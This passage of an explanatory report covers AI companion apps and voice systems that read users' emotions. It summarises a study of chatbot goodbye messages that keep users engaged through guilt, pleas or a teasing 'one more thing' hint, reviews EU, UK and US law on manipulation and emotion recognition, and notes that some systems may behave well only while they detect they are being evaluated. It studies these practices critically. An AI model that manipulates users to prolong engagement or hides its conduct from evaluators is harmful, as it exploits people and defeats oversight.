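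| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The most effective message was the hint, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, a difference of 1.02 standard deviations. People stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy themselves. The researchers found no measurable harm to the company from using the hint. Readers found it more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more likely to say they would quit. Guilt and force annoyed people, so a company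 that cared only about profit would have good reason to choose the hint.

Some of the extra time came from people who were trying to leave politely. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to go, and 43 per cent answered courteously. One wrote "You take care of yourself too" to a chatbot that kept pleading.

All the participants were paid, had talked to the companion for 15 minutes, and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond more strongly, or might have learned to ignore it.

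### Does timing make a message more persuasive?

Everyone in these experiments received a reply at the same point in the conversation, and only the wording varied. The experiments therefore did not test whether the hint would work less well in the middle of a conversation, or better on someone who was exhausted or lonely. With 1,160 new participants, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on first building a relationship, at least over such short periods.

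To test timing itself, researchers would have to make the same offer to people in and out of a vulnerable state and compare the effects. Neither De Freitas and colleagues nor the voice studies made this comparison, so there is no effect size to report for an offer timed to a voice reading.

The gap exists partly because the necessary experiment would be so large. Suppose again that exhausted callers accept an offer 6 per cent of the time and others 4 per cent. If researchers knew for certain who was exhausted, they would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they relied on the exhaustion detector from the example of 100,000 calls, acceptance would be 4.23 per cent among flagged callers and 4.04 per cent among the rest, and they would need about 180,000 calls in each group.

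Few universities could run an experiment to test whether targeting people in vulnerable moments works. A large call centre could do so during its ordinary business, but it would have little reason to publish the result. The lack of published evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that such targeting doesn't work.

### Two EU bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

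Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation when several conditions all hold. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company need not intend harm, and the ban can apply even if the system learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

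The Commission gives the example of a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions so that it can offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. It treats this as manipulation, not lawful persuasion. But the ban still applies only if significant harm is likely. A panicking caller who signs away her savings would meet that condition, whereas a tired caller who pays €30 too much probably would not. The Act also counts harm to a group, so a regulator might argue that thousands of €30 losses add up to significant harm. That argument would be harder to win, however, because the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

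Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if significant harm is likely. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says that loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. By the same reasoning, exhaustion, panic and grief would not count either. Long-lasting depression might, since the Commission's description of disability includes long-term mental impairments. Being deeply in debt can also qualify. The ban therefore protects people in lasting difficulty better than people in temporary distress, whom a well-timed offer would exploit. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still break the ban on manipulation.

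Most of the goodbye messages would probably be legal under these two bans. The Commission says a companion that uses emotional cues to make itself more engaging is unlikely to cause significant harm unless it also manipulates people in ways that could cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Keeping an adult for another 80 seconds is well short of that. The Commission is much stricter about children, warning that an AI system that simulates human emotion can lead them into unhealthy attachments and harm their development.

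### Voice counts, but text and tiredness do not

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers job applicants and employees on probation. The European Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so employers may not use AI to monitor their staff's general stress levels or to detect burnout or depression. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that is banned from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

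The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, including the characteristics of a voice. The definition covers systems that can't identify the speaker, although EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if it can identify a person. Concluding that an employee is angry because she raised her voice is emotion recognition, but reporting only that she raised it is not. An employer can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

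The Commission does not apply the ban to systems that infer emotions only from written text. An employer who transcribed calls and analysed only the words would therefore seem to be outside it. This is odd, because words are often a better clue than the sound of the voice, as they were in the Texas study. A system that processes the sound, such as an audio language model, would be covered even if its answers depended mostly on the words.

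The Act's definition also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, give the example of detecting fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, but the exclusion does not seem to depend on that purpose. A company could therefore probably run a fatigue detector on its staff or customers without triggering any of the rules on emotion recognition. This is how the rules seem to apply to different readings:

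| Reading | Staff, job applicants and students | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, sadness or anxiety from the voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Legal with notice; further duties from December 2027 |
| Burnout or depression from the voice | Banned, in the Commission's view | Probably as for emotions |
| Fatigue or pain from the voice | Not covered | Not covered |
| Emotions from written text alone | Not covered | Not covered |

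The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to all of these, as does data protection law. Lie detection for job applicants probably belongs in the first row, because the definition of emotion recognition includes intentions and the Commission mentions lie detectors among its uses. An EU employer who vetted applicants with a voice stress device, as Californian agencies have done, would be taking a serious legal risk if the device counts as AI.

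### Customers get notice now and safeguards later

Customers have much less protection than employees. A call centre is allowed to track callers' anger, for example to help its employees cope with angry callers, and an advertiser may analyse the voice messages that customers send. The same software could easily analyse both speakers in a recorded call. The Commission expects companies in such situations to take steps to avoid screening their own employees.

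Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the guidelines' examples include a wearable that infers mood, so a product like the one in Meta's application would need such a notice. The company must tell people that a system is operating, but it need not disclose their scores or what it does with them. Because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, a company that screened callers for tiredness would not have to give this notice.

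Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk AI, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Companies were due to meet the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date is now 2 December 2027. The EU amendment that changed it, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

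The postponed duties would deal with several weaknesses in voice products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the changes marked. Providers will have to:

- record their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure
- declare how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for specific groups
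- consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people
- design it so that the people who supervise it remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much.

A company that trained its product on listeners' impressions would have to document what it assumes those impressions measure. Buyers could also ask why a system scored well on actors but had never been tested on ordinary calls. Until December 2027, buyers have to rely on what the seller chooses to tell them.

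### Consumer law in the EU, Britain and the United States

Ordinary consumer law may protect people better against an offer timed to a bad moment. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice is more likely to count as aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This can include a passing state, and the Commission notes that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. A voice reading might help to prove that the trader knew, but the trader could reply that only 12 per cent of its flags were right, so it didn't know that this caller was exhausted.

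Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines vulnerability broadly, to include vulnerability caused by age, health, credulity or a person's circumstances. Exhaustion or bereavement could count as circumstances, though neither would fit the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The test is whether a practice is likely to change such people's decisions about a purchase, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen their vulnerability. A company that had bought software to detect tired callers could hardly claim that their vulnerability was unforeseeable. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

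The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC's long-standing policy is that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it would have a clearer argument than an EU regulator against a company that made thousands of small overcharges. But it would first have to find out what the company was doing, and the unfairness rule doesn't require a company to tell callers that it is analysing their emotions.

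Illinois has a stricter law on biometric information. Companies need written consent before they collect a "voiceprint", and people can sue for damages. But the law is about identifying people, so a company could argue that a program that only estimates how tired a caller sounds never makes a voiceprint. The caller's lawyers would try to show that the software could recognise her voice.

### Design choices that limit misuse

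Processing speech on the user's device keeps recordings away from the company. Amazon did this with Tone, a feature of its Halo fitness band that told people how they came across to others. The Hacker News reports that the band analysed speech on the user's phone and then deleted it. Senator Amy Klobuchar still pressed regulators about the data that Halo collected, and The Next Web says that Amazon left the microphones out of the next model after a public backlash. Local processing prevents leaks and stops a company from building a central archive, but it doesn't stop an assistant on the device from immediately using what it infers about the speaker, for example to suggest a purchase.

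Deleting emotion scores after each conversation limits what a company can learn about lasting states, because it can no longer average many weak readings. The company must also delete the recordings, or it could recalculate the scores later. Neither deletion helps if a sales system has learned directly from past purchases which vocal patterns tend to precede a sale, because such a system may never produce an emotion score to delete.

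Testers can detect that kind of targeting by comparing how an assistant treats different voices. They would play it identically worded requests recorded in calm, tired and distressed voices, then compare the prices it quotes, the number of extras it offers and how readily it accepts a refusal. If the assistant offered extras in 20 per cent of calm conversations and 24 per cent of tired ones, testers would need about 1,700 conversations with each voice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is affordable if software runs the conversations.

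The acted or synthetic distress used in such a test may not sound like real distress, so an assistant could pass and still treat desperate people differently. The Commission also warns of systems that learn to detect when they are being evaluated and behave well only until the evaluation ends. An auditor could check real calls instead, but would need some measure of which callers were distressed, and a company that has properly deleted its scores and recordings will have none. One solution is to ask a small random sample of callers for permission to keep their recordings. The auditor could then ask them how they felt and delete everything after the check.

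### Using the same signal to help

A complete ban on reading vulnerable states would also prevent useful applications. The Commission considers it beneficial to detect drowsiness in drivers and warn them to rest, and it places software that analyses the voices of emergency callers outside the ban on emotion recognition. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects banks and insurers to recognise customers made vulnerable by circumstances such as illness or bereavement, and to respond to their needs. A British bank could therefore argue that it needs voice analysis to treat customers well.

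The fitness coach in Meta's patent application shows how easily help can turn into pressure. The coach eases off if the system detects signs that the wearer is tired or discouraged, but may "admonish" them if it detects signs that they are slacking and have energy to spare. Both responses depend on the same reading of the wearer's state, so if that reading is wrong, the coach could scold an exhausted person.

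A company could use the reading only to trigger actions that it doesn't profit from and that the person can decline, such as slowing down, offering a human adviser or suggesting that the person decide the next day. Its sales and pricing systems would have no access to the reading. Outside tests matter because this arrangement depends on the company's willingness to keep to it.

Some protections don't require analysing anyone's voice. EU consumers, for example, can withdraw within 14 days from most contracts they make by phone or online. This helps exhausted callers, including those a detector would miss. The case for detection is stronger where a later change of mind can't undo the damage, such as when someone is about to send their savings to a fraudster or is thinking of suicide.

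A helpful response and an exploitative one can begin the same way. A companion app that detected despair in a user's goodbye could say "before you go" to offer a crisis line number or to prolong the session. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to look at what the app said next and whether it let the user leave.
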